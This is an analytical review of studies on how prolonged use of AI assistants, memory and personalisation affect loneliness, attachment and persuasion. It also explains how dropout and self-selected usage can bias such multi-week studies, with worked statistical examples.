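In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group (p = 0.03), and the difference was still there two weeks after they resumed using AI. The two-week group also saw more people in person and spent more time socialising.

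Most of these participants used AI mainly for practical work, and some reported that without it they asked other people for help. Neutral and sycophantic AIs would both replace such requests, so both could leave people with equally little company. This would reconcile the result with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that social time did not change. But participants in the deactivation experiment knew they had given up AI, and some may have made a special effort to see friends, or reported feeling better because they expected to.

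Ibrahim and colleagues included a group without AI, but that group completed only the first and last surveys. The study therefore can't show how social satisfaction or advice-seeking would have changed from week to week without the conversations.

### Opinions on outside issues

Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants about themselves, their relationships and the AI, but not about their opinions on politics or other topics. A sycophantic AI might still affect such opinions over time, for example by making people more certain of what they already think. In this trial, though, people who used the sycophantic AI felt no more certain about their personal dilemmas than people who used the neutral one.

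In the political conversations, Kirk and colleagues had the AI argue in favour of a policy, and participants rated their support for it before and afterwards. Once a week, participants also talked with the AI about a moral dilemma and about whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. The main results don't cover any of these opinions, and the researchers have kept the analysis of the moral and donation tasks for a separate paper.

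These data could help show whether an assistant becomes more persuasive as people get to know it, which the field experiment on universal basic income left open. About 1,000 people were assigned to political conversations with the same AI for a month. If familiarity makes the AI more persuasive, the twentieth conversation should change opinions more than the first, and if closeness does too, the increase should be larger with the warm versions.

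The AI could seem to become more persuasive over time only because of the order in which participants chose subjects. They picked each day's subject from a menu of 25 and may have started with the ones they cared about most. Later conversations would then have covered subjects on which their opinions were weaker and easier to change. Comparing the trend between the warm and cold versions would largely avoid this problem, because both groups chose from the same menu. It still wouldn't show what happens when an AI argues for the same policy repeatedly, since the subject usually changed from day to day.

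## Trials of whether an AI's memory of the user increases its influence

Two trials have given some users an AI with memory and others one without. Users noticed the memory, but it had little effect on most of what the researchers measured. One trial lasted five days and the other four weeks, and in both cases the researchers did not report whether memory helped the AI change opinions about outside issues. People often expect memory to make an AI more persuasive, because it could draw examples from a user's job, drop arguments that have already failed, and sound like someone who knows the user.

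The expectation that memory increases an AI's influence comes partly from a debating experiment at EPFL, a Swiss university. According to EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion*, people who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal information were far more likely to change their opinion than people who debated humans. Without the information, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than humans, according to PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*. These results alone don't prove that the information made GPT-4 more persuasive, because GPT-4 could be about equally persuasive with and without it, even if only one version did significantly better than humans.

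Experiments that include an untailored AI for comparison have found weaker evidence that personalisation increases influence. Hackenburg and colleagues found a gain of less than half a point from personal information. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes a similar result in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues. Personalisation looked like the most effective strategy across three experiments in which every participant got a personalised chatbot. A fourth experiment included people whose chatbot did not personalise, and found no significant difference.

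### How an assistant remembers

An assistant's memory is usually text. Software stores notes about past conversations and puts some of them into the model's context, which is everything the model reads before it writes a reply. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory has changed. In 2024, ChatGPT mostly saved facts when users gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip. Since 2025, a background process has also drawn on past chats, and the 2026 version combines many of them into a summary that it keeps up to date. For example, after a trip to Singapore, it changes "going" to "went".

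OpenAI designed the new system for "multi-year time horizons". According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the system can also use files and connected apps such as Gmail, but it does not keep every detail or search the user's history for every reply.

### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut and colleagues compared an AI's memory of earlier conversations with a profile prepared in advance. Participants talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, with a set topic each day, such as personal boundaries. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three assistants. The control assistant started afresh every day. The memory assistant received a summary of all earlier sessions, which another model updated each night. The summary was meant to include details as specific as "has fond childhood memories of eating fondue". The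 third assistant received a profile based on a survey that all participants had filled in beforehand, covering personality, politics, values, hobbies and recent life events.

Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and dropout did not differ detectably between the groups. The analysis covers 992 of them. Participants noticed the personalisation, rating the memory assistant 0.80 points more personalised than the control on a seven-point scale, and the profile assistant 0.94 points more.

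The researchers measured closeness, a form of attachment, by asking people to choose among seven pictures in which circles representing themselves and the AI overlapped to different degrees. The table shows how much this score and others rose with each session.

| Outcome | Rise per session, control | Extra rise with memory | Extra rise with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the AI (out of 7) | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
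| Willingness to act on the day's advice (out of 7) | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Feeling that the conversation was intimate or deep (out of 7) | 0.11 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Personal disclosures counted in the conversation | 0.16 | 0.10 | not given |

Closeness in the control group rose by about 0.6 points between the first and last sessions. People also found the AI more competent and more useful as the days went on, whichever assistant they had. Of the extra rises in the table, only those in disclosures with memory and in willingness to act on advice with the profile are statistically significant. The researchers did not correct either result for the number of outcomes they tested.

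The trial found no clear effect of memory on closeness, but it does not rule one out. Closeness grew by an estimated 0.03 points more per session with memory, and the published standard error implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.09, so memory could have sped up the growth of closeness by more than half. The researchers planned the trial to detect effects of about 0.3 SD, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

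#### A gap before there was anything to remember

After the first session, people with the memory assistant were 0.34 points less willing to act on its advice than the control group, and people with the profile assistant were 0.39 points less willing. Memory can't explain the 0.34-point gap, because the memory assistant had nothing to remember yet.

Akbulut and colleagues point out that both personalised assistants had different written instructions from the control assistant, which may explain the gap. Elsewhere they suggest that advice may be less welcome from an AI that seems to know things about a person it has only just met. That might apply to the profile assistant, but the gap was almost as large when the memory assistant had no information about the user. Both personalised assistants were instructed to give very few generic replies, so the memory assistant may have guessed at what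 would suit people it knew nothing about.

The gap is about as large as the control group's total rise over five days. By the last session it had shrunk to about 0.26 points with memory and 0.19 with the profile, judging by the fitted trends. A control assistant with the same instructions and an empty memory would have better isolated the effect of memory.

#### What people told the AI

The researchers counted disclosures by having another model pick out feelings, opinions, experiences and facts about the speaker in each participant's messages. People with the memory assistant averaged 3.34 disclosures per conversation, compared with 3.04 in the control group (p = 0.052 after correction). They shared more opinions and personal experiences in particular, but did not rate their conversations as deeper or more intimate.

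If this faster growth is real, the effect of memory could compound, because a user who reveals more gives the assistant more to remember and use. Over five days, though, the additional disclosures did not detectably increase users' closeness to the assistant or their willingness to take its advice.

At the end of the week, people who had used the assistant with the profile were 0.30 points more comfortable asking a human expert for advice than the control group, and the difference remained significant after correction. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the profile and memory had different effects because an AI working from a file feels like a machine, while one that recalls yesterday's conversation feels more like a person and so more like a substitute for one. They did not test this explanation, and people rated the memory assistant no friendlier than the others.

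### The paperclip test

Saying that one would act on advice costs nothing, so Akbulut and colleagues also tested reliance with money at stake. After the last session, participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip. They expected 10 cents for each use that was physically possible and another $2 if every use on their list was. An assistant offered 20 ready-made suggestions, and participants could copy as many as they liked. Ten were sensible, such as resetting a router, and ten were supposed to be impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread. (Everyone received the full bonus in the end.)

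The researchers defined over-reliance as the number of impossible suggestions a person copied. On average, people who had used the memory assistant copied 0.12 more than the control group, and people who had used the profile assistant copied 0.17 more. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

Memory seemed to make people copy more of the sensible suggestions, by 0.48 on average (d = 0.17, p = 0.027). This comparison was not a planned outcome, and the researchers did not correct it for multiple tests. Even if the effect is real, it isn't over-reliance, because copying a good suggestion was a reasonable way to earn 10 cents.

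The task is also an imperfect measure. Some of the "impossible" uses are arguably possible, since a magnetised steel paperclip can serve as a compass needle. Everyone saw the same suggestions, so the assistant could not tailor them to what it had learned about each person. People who have come to trust an AI's advice about family problems also might not trust its suggestions about paperclips.

### Why answers rose in every group

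Participants felt closer to the AI and more confident in it over time, which Akbulut and colleagues attribute to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but everyone in the trial used an AI, so the rise could also come from participants getting used to the website, or settling into the study and answering more generously.

The topics may also have contributed to the rise in willingness to act on advice, if everyone followed the researchers' list in order. The first topic is a "blueprint" for a healthy relationship, and the fifth is a plan for a difficult conversation with a particular person. Advice about the conversation seems easier to act on. Neither problem affects the comparisons between assistants.

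### Four weeks with and without memory

Kirk and colleagues varied memory as well as warmth in their month-long trial. For 999 participants, another model summarised each day's conversation, and later each week's. The software added these summaries to the AI's instructions. The summaries covered facts about the user, their preferences and emotions, the advice the AI had given, and anything it had claimed about itself. For the other 997, the AI began every conversation with no information from earlier ones.

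Users could tell whether the AI had memory. Those whose AI had it gave an average score of 83.6 out of 100 when asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, compared with 33.0 for those whose AI did not. But memory did not detectably change how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the AI, or their emotional and social health.

Memory did change how people saw the AI. Participants whose AI had memory rated it 3.0 points closer to a friend on a 100-point scale from tool to friend (interval 0.5 to 5.5), about a fifth of the effect of warmth. They also rated AI assistants as seeming 4.5 points more conscious during use, which is a change in belief, but only about AI.

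Kirk and colleagues suggest that memory added little because warmth already makes an AI seem to remember the user. Among people whose AI had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with a cold version did. If this explanation is right, memory should have made more difference with the cold versions, but the main results do not compare memory's effect between warm and cold versions.

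A smaller field study suggests that users can value a chatbot's memory without rating its advice more highly. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) compares two stress-management chatbots. Both received summaries of earlier chats, and one also remembered measurements from a wearable device. That chatbot's users found it more personal and wrote more about their bodies, but they rated its recommendations about the same as the other group rated theirs.

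### When tailoring weakens an argument

Yazan and colleagues varied both personal references and warmth in a single-session trial with 407 people in the UK. They invented a city that was planning a flood barrier, so nobody had an opinion beforehand. Participants read an expert recommendation to set money aside for the project's risks. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks, using the same prepared arguments for everyone. It explained the arguments to one group with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies, added praise and emojis for another, did both for a third, and did neither for the rest.

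The plain assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding only personal references made it 7.1 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, and adding only warmth made it 7.2 points less persuasive, with moderate evidence for each effect (p = 0.03). With both added, it was 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies diluted the arguments, because they added about 21 words but no information about the budget. Personal references may also sound odd from an otherwise neutral assistant. Neither style changed reliance. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the AI.

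The result is a warning about conspicuous tailoring more than about memory, because this assistant told people it would explain things "based on your background". Akbulut and colleagues instructed their assistant to be subtle, and a commercial assistant can be subtle too.

The best evidence that personal information can increase an AI's influence comes from a study of whether people follow its advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied 2,302 UK adults, most of whom discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 77.7% of those whose AI had seen their survey answers reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% of those whose AI had not. The uncertainty interval for this difference only just excludes zero.

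These are also self-reports, and 59.5% of a control group that had only chatted about hobbies said they had followed the AI's advice. Still, Akbulut and colleagues asked people on the day what they intended to do, and what people report doing weeks later is arguably a better measure of reliance. Luettgau and colleagues gave the AI a profile for one conversation, so their result shows what knowing about the user can add to the AI's influence, but not what accumulating memories would add.

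### Can a few weeks of memories stand for years?

By the last session of the five-day trial, the memory assistant had summaries of 60 to 80 minutes of conversation. By the twentieth session of the month-long trial, the AI had summaries of roughly one and a half to three hours. Someone who talks to an assistant for 15 minutes a day has about 90 hours of conversation with it in a year.

A longer history may not increase influence proportionally, because the assistant has to compress it. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, gave 19 people a companion with memory for 14 days. Participants rated its guidance as more helpful over time, but even in this short period the companion sometimes forgot their corrections and repeated its advice. The study had no comparison version without memory, so the researchers can't tell whether memory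 caused the improvement. Users of both chatbots in the stress study also complained that the chatbots forgot earlier conversations, although both had summaries of them.

The five-day trial gives partial evidence about long-term use. Its profile assistant started with more facts about each person's values, personality and life than most assistants would gather in a week, yet people felt no closer to it than to an assistant given no information about them. If having many facts about a person were enough to deepen attachment, the trial should have shown some sign of it.

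However, years of use could give an assistant other kinds of information. Akbulut and colleagues told their assistants to use only what participants had stated and not to speculate, and they note that email archives, browsing history or calendars might have different effects. A long history could also show which arguments a person has accepted before, and what mood they were in. A survey can't easily capture that, and an assistant can learn it only by trying to persuade the person repeatedly.

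Neither trial gave the AI much chance to use its memory of the user to increase its influence. In the five-day trial, its job was to help people think through their relationships. In the political half of the month-long trial, the AI argued for policies, but usually a different one each day.

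## Dropout and self-selection in multi-week studies

Random assignment makes groups comparable only at the start of a study. Over several weeks, some participants quit, and those who stay often decide how much to use the AI. Either choice can depend on how the AI behaves, so comparing the people who remain, or heavy users with light ones, may show an effect that the AI never had or miss a real one.

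### How dropout can create a false effect

Suppose researchers give 1,000 people an assistant that argues for a policy and another 1,000 a neutral one. Everyone starts at 50 on a 100-point scale of support for the policy. Over eight weeks, the news raises half of each group to 60 and lowers the other half to 40. The assistants have no effect on anyone, so if everyone stayed in the study, both groups would average 50.

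But people whose support is falling find it irritating to hear the policy praised, and 200 of them quit the persuasive group. That leaves 500 people at 60 and 300 at 40:

(500 × 60 + 300 × 40) / 800 = 52.5

If nobody leaves the neutral group, its average is still 50, and the persuasive assistant appears to have raised support by 2.5 points. Subtracting each person's first rating from their last doesn't remove this difference, because everyone started at 50.

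When real effects are small, far fewer departures could matter. Velez and colleagues found an effect of 0.034 SD for covert persuasion, which would be about a third of a point in this example, where the SD is 10 points. Only 33 irritated people would have to leave a group of 1,000 to produce a false effect of that size. In the field experiment, about 19% of each group missed the final survey.

The similar dropout rates in that experiment are reassuring, but different kinds of people may still have left each group. In the table, the persuasive group is unchanged, with an average of 52.5 after 200 people quit, while the people who leave the neutral group vary.

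| Who leaves the neutral group | Average of those who stay | False effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 2.5 |
| 100 whose support rose and 100 whose support fell | 50 | 2.5 |
| 200 whose support rose | 47.5 | 5 |
| 200 whose support fell | 52.5 | 0 |

In the last three rows both groups lose 20% of their members, yet the false effect ranges from 0 to 5 points.

### Talk2AI: four weeks of debate and a 29% sample

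Dropout was heavy in one of the few studies in which people discussed the same subject with the same AI for several weeks. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of weekly conversations with Italian adults in spring 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Each person had four conversations about one topic, which was climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished all four conversations. After checking for incomplete or careless answers, the researchers kept 770, or 29% of those who registered.

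Participants had to open with a message of at least 50 words, continue for ten turns, and then write another 50 words about the topic. The model had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the person's arguments and to "never allow the user to change the subject". People who disliked being corrected, or had little to say about math anxiety, had a good reason to quit. The researchers invited a panel that matched the Italian population by age, gender and region, but the people who finished were probably more patient and fonder of arguing than the average Italian.

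Most of the people who dropped out seem to have done so early. Participants started 5,214 conversations, and the 814 who finished the study account for at least 3,256 of them, so the other 1,830 started at most about one each on average. Their first-week answers could show whether they differed from the people who stayed, but the public files contain records only for the final 770 participants, so outside researchers can't make the comparison.

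Talk2AI also lacks a control group that didn't debate an AI, so if participants' convictions weakened over the month, we can't tell whether they would have weakened anyway. Random assignment allows a comparison between the four models, but only if similar kinds of people dropped out from each. The models had no assigned position to argue for, so the study tests the effect of being challenged more than the effect of being pushed in a particular direction.

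#### Asking people whether they changed their minds

The main measure of opinion change is one question, "How much has this conversation changed your opinion", which people answered after each conversation on a scale of 1 to 100. The scale doesn't show the direction of the change, so someone who switched sides and someone who became more certain of their original view could both answer 70.

People may also misjudge how much their opinions changed. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), participants found a model more persuasive when it shared their view, but their opinions before and after the conversation differed more when the model disagreed with them. Some of this difference is expected, because people who already agree with a model have less room to move toward its view. Still, a study that only asked participants how persuasive the model was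 would have wrongly concluded that the agreeing model changed opinions more.

Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) analysed Talk2AI's opinion data in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*. They found "longitudinal inertia in convictions", which they take as a sign that people were to some extent anchored to their initial views. That is plausible, but dropout could also explain the result, since people who felt their views changing, or who resented being challenged, may have left the study. The title's claim about susceptible people is also uncertain, because without a comparison group it is hard to distinguish people whom the AI can persuade from people who tend to say that conversations changed their mind.

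### Correcting for the people who left

Researchers have several ways to correct for dropout, and each replaces the missing answers with an assumption.

One correction is to give extra weight to people who stayed but resemble those who left. In the earlier example, suppose a survey in week 4 had already shown whose support was falling. Of the 500 such people in the persuasive group, 300 stayed, so each had a 60% chance of staying. Counting each of the 300 about 1.67 times (1/0.6) makes them represent all 500, and the group's average returns to 50.

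The correction works here because the week-4 survey measured the irritation that made people leave. The correction assumes that people with the same earlier answers would have given the same final answers on average, whether or not they stayed. If the researchers knew only age and gender, and irritated people of every age quit, the weights would barely change the result and the false 2.5 points would remain. Asking participants each week how annoying they find the AI would make the assumption more plausible, but it would still miss people who became annoyed after the last survey they answered.

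Worst-case bounds don't require guessing why people left. Researchers calculate them by giving every missing person the lowest possible rating, then the highest. With 200 people missing from the persuasive group and nobody from the neutral one, the persuasive group's average could be anywhere from 42 to 62, so the effect is between −8 and 12 points. If the neutral group also loses 200 people, as in the second row of the table, the range becomes −18 to 22, which is too wide to detect an effect of a few points. Lin and colleagues got a much more precise answer by assuming that everyone who failed to return had gone back to their original opinion, but they had no follow-up ratings from those people to check this against.

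#### Lee bounds

The economist David Lee proposed narrower bounds in 2009. They require that assignment affect dropout in only one direction. In the example, that means anyone who would stay with the persuasive assistant would also stay with the neutral one.

If that holds, the 1,000 people who finished in the neutral group include about 200 who would have quit with the persuasive assistant. Nobody knows which 200, so the researchers try both extremes. Removing the 200 lowest ratings raises the neutral average to 52.5 and gives an effect of 0. Removing the 200 highest lowers it to 47.5 and gives an effect of 5. The effect on people who would have finished with either assistant is therefore between 0 and 5 points, a range that just includes the true value of zero.

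Lee's bounds narrow as the two dropout rates get closer, and when the rates are equal they shrink to a single number because there is nobody to remove. In the second row of the table that number is 2.5, which is wrong. The assumption fails there because some people quit the persuasive assistant out of irritation, while others quit the neutral one out of boredom. The same could easily happen in a trial of warm and cold AI if reserved people quit the warm version and sociable people quit the cold one. If the dropout rates were also equal, the misleading result would look as precise as possible.

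#### Heckman selection models

The economist James Heckman developed another approach in the 1970s. It uses two linked equations, one for who answers the final survey and one for what they think, and allows for hidden traits that affect both. It works best when something changes whether people answer but can't change their opinions, such as a bonus that researchers offer to a random half of participants.

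Suppose 70% of people answer without a bonus, and their support averages 56 points. With a bonus, 85% answer and the average is 54. If the bonus put nobody off, the additional 15% must have averaged about 45:

(0.85 × 54 − 0.70 × 56) / 0.15 ≈ 45

So reluctant participants support the policy less than eager ones do, and the 15% who refused even with a bonus may support it less still. The standard model extrapolates how much less by assuming that the hidden traits follow a bell-shaped distribution. Without a bonus or something similar, the correction depends entirely on that assumption, and researchers can do little to check it with the data.

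Researchers can avoid some of the missing answers by continuing to survey people who stop talking to the AI, so that those who lose interest in it stay in the comparison. In Talk2AI, anyone who skipped a conversation also disappeared from the dataset.

### When people choose their own dose

Even if no one drops out, a study can mislead when participants choose how much to use the AI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks, during which they exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the AI, and problematic use of it.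 Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial can't show the effect of having one.

The two versions of the paper reach different conclusions. In March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported benefits of voice, using statistical models that controlled for daily usage time. The abstract of the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

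#### Why controlling for use can mislead

Controlling for use may not make the comparison fair, because how much people use a chatbot can depend on which chatbot they get. In this trial, average use ranged from 4.35 to 6.16 minutes a day across assigned conditions.

Suppose 200 people get a text chatbot and 200 get a voice chatbot. Half of each group are lonely and score 60 on a loneliness scale, while the other half score 40. Neither chatbot changes anyone's score. All the lonely people become heavy users. Among the others, those with the text chatbot use it only lightly, but half of those with the voice chatbot become heavy users because it is more fun.

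| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 100 people, average 60 | 150 people, average 53.3 |
| Light users | 100 people, average 40 | 50 people, average 40 |
| Everyone | 200 people, average 50 | 200 people, average 50 |

The bottom row compares the randomly assigned groups and correctly shows that voice has no effect on loneliness. Among heavy users, loneliness is 6.7 points lower with voice only because voice brought less lonely people into the heavy-use group.

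Controlling for use can also hide a real harm. If voice made people lonelier by getting them to talk to the chatbot for longer, comparing people with equal use would remove that effect. Researchers can safely control for anything they measured before assignment, such as loneliness at the start, because the chatbot can't have changed it. Analysing only the people who finished a study is a version of the same mistake, since the AI can affect who finishes.

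The revised abstract doesn't explain why the benefits of voice disappeared. Removing daily use from the main analysis could have caused this, because the estimate would then come from a comparison like the one in the bottom row.

The absence of significant effects does not rule out small ones. If participants were split equally among the three modes, each mode had about 327 people, and a simple comparison between two modes would have a margin of error of about 0.15 SD. Controlling for people's starting answers would narrow that margin somewhat.

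#### What heavy use might mean

The worse outcomes among heavy users are harder to interpret because nobody was assigned to use the chatbot heavily. Heavy use may have done harm, or people who were already lonely may have used the chatbot more. Controlling for loneliness at the start would help with the second possibility, but it wouldn't account for later events, such as a breakup in week two that made someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot. Fang and colleagues also found more dependence and problematic use among people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more drawn to it, but those feelings could also increase use. Velez and colleagues avoided a similar problem by predicting each person's exposure from conversations held before the persuasion began.

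### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

Self-selection becomes harder to deal with when it continues for months, because the outcome can start to affect how much people use the AI. A lonely person may turn to a chatbot, become lonelier, and use it more.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. Increased use, in turn, predicted increased isolation.

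The second link is more worrying but has weaker support. It appeared when Folk and Dunn used a single question about emotional isolation, but not when they used a broader measure of social connection. They describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. Dropout adds some doubt because only 979 of 2,149 participants (46%) completed all four surveys (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*).

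If use makes people lonelier and loneliness makes them use AI more, the two effects would reinforce each other, though not necessarily without limit. Suppose one extra hour of use a week makes a person 2 points lonelier by the next survey, and those 2 points lead to an extra quarter of an hour of weekly use by the survey after that. That quarter-hour adds another half a point, and each later round is a quarter the size of the one before, so the effect dies out. It would keep growing only if each extra hour led to more than one further hour. Hedrih reports that average use did not change significantly over the year, which is evidence against such growth for people in general, although it could still happen in a few individuals.

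#### Cross-lagged models

A common tool for this kind of data is the cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each measure from the previous values of both:

loneliness now = a × loneliness last time + b × use last time

use now = c × use last time + d × loneliness last time

The number b shows whether heavier users become lonelier than lighter users who were equally lonely in the last survey. Lasting differences between people can make b positive even if use does not cause loneliness.

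Suppose two people both score 50 for loneliness in March. Ana usually scores 60 and had a good month, while Ben usually scores 40 and had a bad one. By July both are back to normal. Ana also uses the chatbot more, because she is lonely most of the time. Since the two had the same score in March, the model attributes the 20-point difference in July to Ana's heavier chatbot use, even though the chatbot affected neither person's loneliness.

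In research on older media, results have also depended on the method. Fam and Männikkö (2025) combined longitudinal studies of loneliness and problematic media use and found a weaker relationship over time when they used estimated regression coefficients. The studies' results were also unevenly spread, which can happen when small studies with weak findings go unpublished.

#### Comparing people with themselves

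Hamaker and colleagues proposed a within-person version of the model in 2015. It estimates each person's usual level of loneliness and chatbot use, then tests whether people become lonelier than usual after using a chatbot more than usual. Ana's use in March was normal for her, so her return to 60 no longer counts as evidence against the chatbot. The model removes every stable difference between people, including unmeasured ones. It needs at least three waves, and more are better.

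Comparing each person's answers over time can't remove causes that change during the study. If Ana loses her job in March, losing it may lead her to use the chatbot more that month and also leave her lonelier in July. Surveys four months apart will also miss an effect that fades within a week.

Another drawback for studying cumulative influence is that the model discards much of the evidence about slow, lasting change. It can detect the effect of an unusual month, but if years of heavy use have already raised Ana's usual loneliness from 50 to 60, it treats 60 as her fixed baseline.

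#### Following whole histories of use

In 2000, Robins, Hernán and Brumback described the marginal structural model, a method for estimating the effect of a whole history of exposure. They designed it for cases in which a variable biases the estimate whether or not researchers control for it in the ordinary way. For example, loneliness in July affects how much people use a chatbot in the autumn, so leaving it out makes the chatbot's effect look worse than it is. But loneliness in July may itself result from use in the spring, so controlling for it removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

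The method instead weights each person by 1 divided by the chance that someone like them would use the chatbot as heavily or lightly as they did. Suppose 80 of 100 lonely people go on to use a chatbot heavily, compared with 20 of 100 others. The 80 lonely heavy users count 1.25 times each and the 20 lonely light users count 5 times each, so both groups count as 100 people. The same happens among the people who aren't lonely. In the weighted data, heavy and light users are equally likely to have been lonely beforehand, so researchers can compare them without controlling for loneliness in the usual way. They can repeat this at every wave and multiply each person's weights together to compare a year of heavy use with a year of light use. They can also include each person's chance of staying in the study in the same weights.

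The weights can balance only what the researchers measured. A breakup that no survey asked about biases the result, and so does an unmeasured lasting trait such as shyness, which the within-person model would have removed. Folk and Dunn did ask about breakups, moves and other major events, but no list can cover every event. The method also needs some people of every kind at every level of use. A person whose level of use is unusual for someone like them three times in a row, with a 20% chance each time, would count 125 times, and a handful of such people could determine the result. Researchers usually rescale or cap extreme weights, which makes the estimate steadier but can bring back some of the bias.

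Experiments avoid these problems because researchers decide who uses the AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes one in which Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to another student or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues is consistent with the link from use to loneliness that Folk and Dunn found, but it tested a two-week break from mostly practical use, which is a poor guide to how seeking company from a chatbot for a year affects people.

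## Companion-app users followed for weeks and months

The longest trial described so far lasted about twelve weeks, and its participants used an assistant that the researchers supplied. People on companion apps choose their own AI characters and sometimes keep talking to them for years. Researchers can't randomly assign anyone a relationship like that. They can survey people who already have one, but those people are self-selected.

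### A year on Character.AI

Character.AI is an app where users talk to AI characters, including fictional heroes, mentors, therapists and romantic partners. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 of its US users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. They measured engagement by intensity, use for companionship, and self-disclosure, meaning how comfortable people felt sharing personal matters with the characters. The intensity measure combined daily chatting time and agreement with statements such as "Character chatbots have become part of my daily routine".

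Heavy users tended to remain heavier users than others over the year, though their own use may have fallen. Someone whose intensity of use was 1 SD above average in the first survey was, on average, 0.43 SD above average in the second. Of the 439 people who returned for the second survey, 108 had stopped using the app. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbots at least partly as companions rose from 173 to 217.

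Heavier users reported slightly lower wellbeing. The researchers measured wellbeing with six statements about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support from others. After they adjusted for answers in the first survey, each additional standard deviation (SD) of intensity in the second survey was associated with 0.08 SD lower wellbeing (interval 0.01 to 0.14). A difference of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to a point where about 53% of people have higher wellbeing. Companionship and self-disclosure had similarly small links to wellbeing, and some were not statistically significant.

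Zhang and colleagues conclude that less time with other people "mainly" explains these links, but their own figures suggest a smaller role. Each additional SD of intensity went with 0.17 SD less time with others in person, and each additional SD of time in person went with 0.14 SD higher wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through personal contact:

0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 SD

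That is less than a third of the total, and the remaining 0.06 SD was no longer statistically significant. Some of the link between contact and wellbeing may also arise because three of the six wellbeing statements are about social life.

The first survey took place after people had started using the app, and half of the participants had already used it for more than a year. If their first months of use had made them lonelier, the researchers would have counted that loneliness as part of the baseline. The sample also excluded anyone who had tried the app, felt worse and quit before the study began.

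#### Who was missing a year later

63% of participants did not complete the second survey, but few of them seem to have refused it. About 704 of the 743 missing people were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. About 92% of the participants the researchers could still reach returned.

The people who dropped out still differed from those who stayed. Heavier users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. If heavy users with high wellbeing were especially likely to drop out, heavy use would look worse among the remaining participants than it really was.

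Zhang and colleagues corrected for dropout with a Heckman selection model, which relied partly on how many tasks participants had previously completed on Prolific. That number strongly predicted who came back, but people who complete many paid surveys may also see fewer friends, which would make the correction less reliable.

### Which change came first

Zhang and colleagues propose that chatting with characters reduces the time users spend with other people, which then lowers their wellbeing. But they asked about in-person time with others only in the second survey, where they also measured that year's engagement and wellbeing. Those answers can show whether the three are correlated, but not which changed first.

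Suppose one user becomes depressed eight months into the study, stops going out and spends the evenings chatting with characters. Another moves to a new city, loses touch with friends and downloads more characters for company. In the second survey, both report heavy use, little social contact and low wellbeing, just as they would if chatting had driven their friends away. Adjusting for wellbeing in the first survey doesn't help, because both were fine then.

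The researchers also can't tell whether heavy users saw people less than they used to. They may have seen fewer people all along.

Another survey of companion users shows how easily different causal explanations can fit the same answers. For *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of Replika and Character.AI. They tested 840 possible chains in which a user's view of the AI leads to a feeling of social connection, then to more engagement or disclosure, and finally to a stronger bond. Every chain was statistically significant except those involving one measure of disclosure. When they swapped the two middle steps, about half of the significant chains remained significant.

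Engagement in the first survey is more useful for working out which came first, because it was measured a year before the final wellbeing score. Zhang and colleagues found no detectable direct link between the two (−0.03 SD, interval −0.13 to 0.06). Early use could still be harmful, because this estimate excludes any effect it has by keeping people engaged. An effect might also fade within weeks, so that only recent use would matter.

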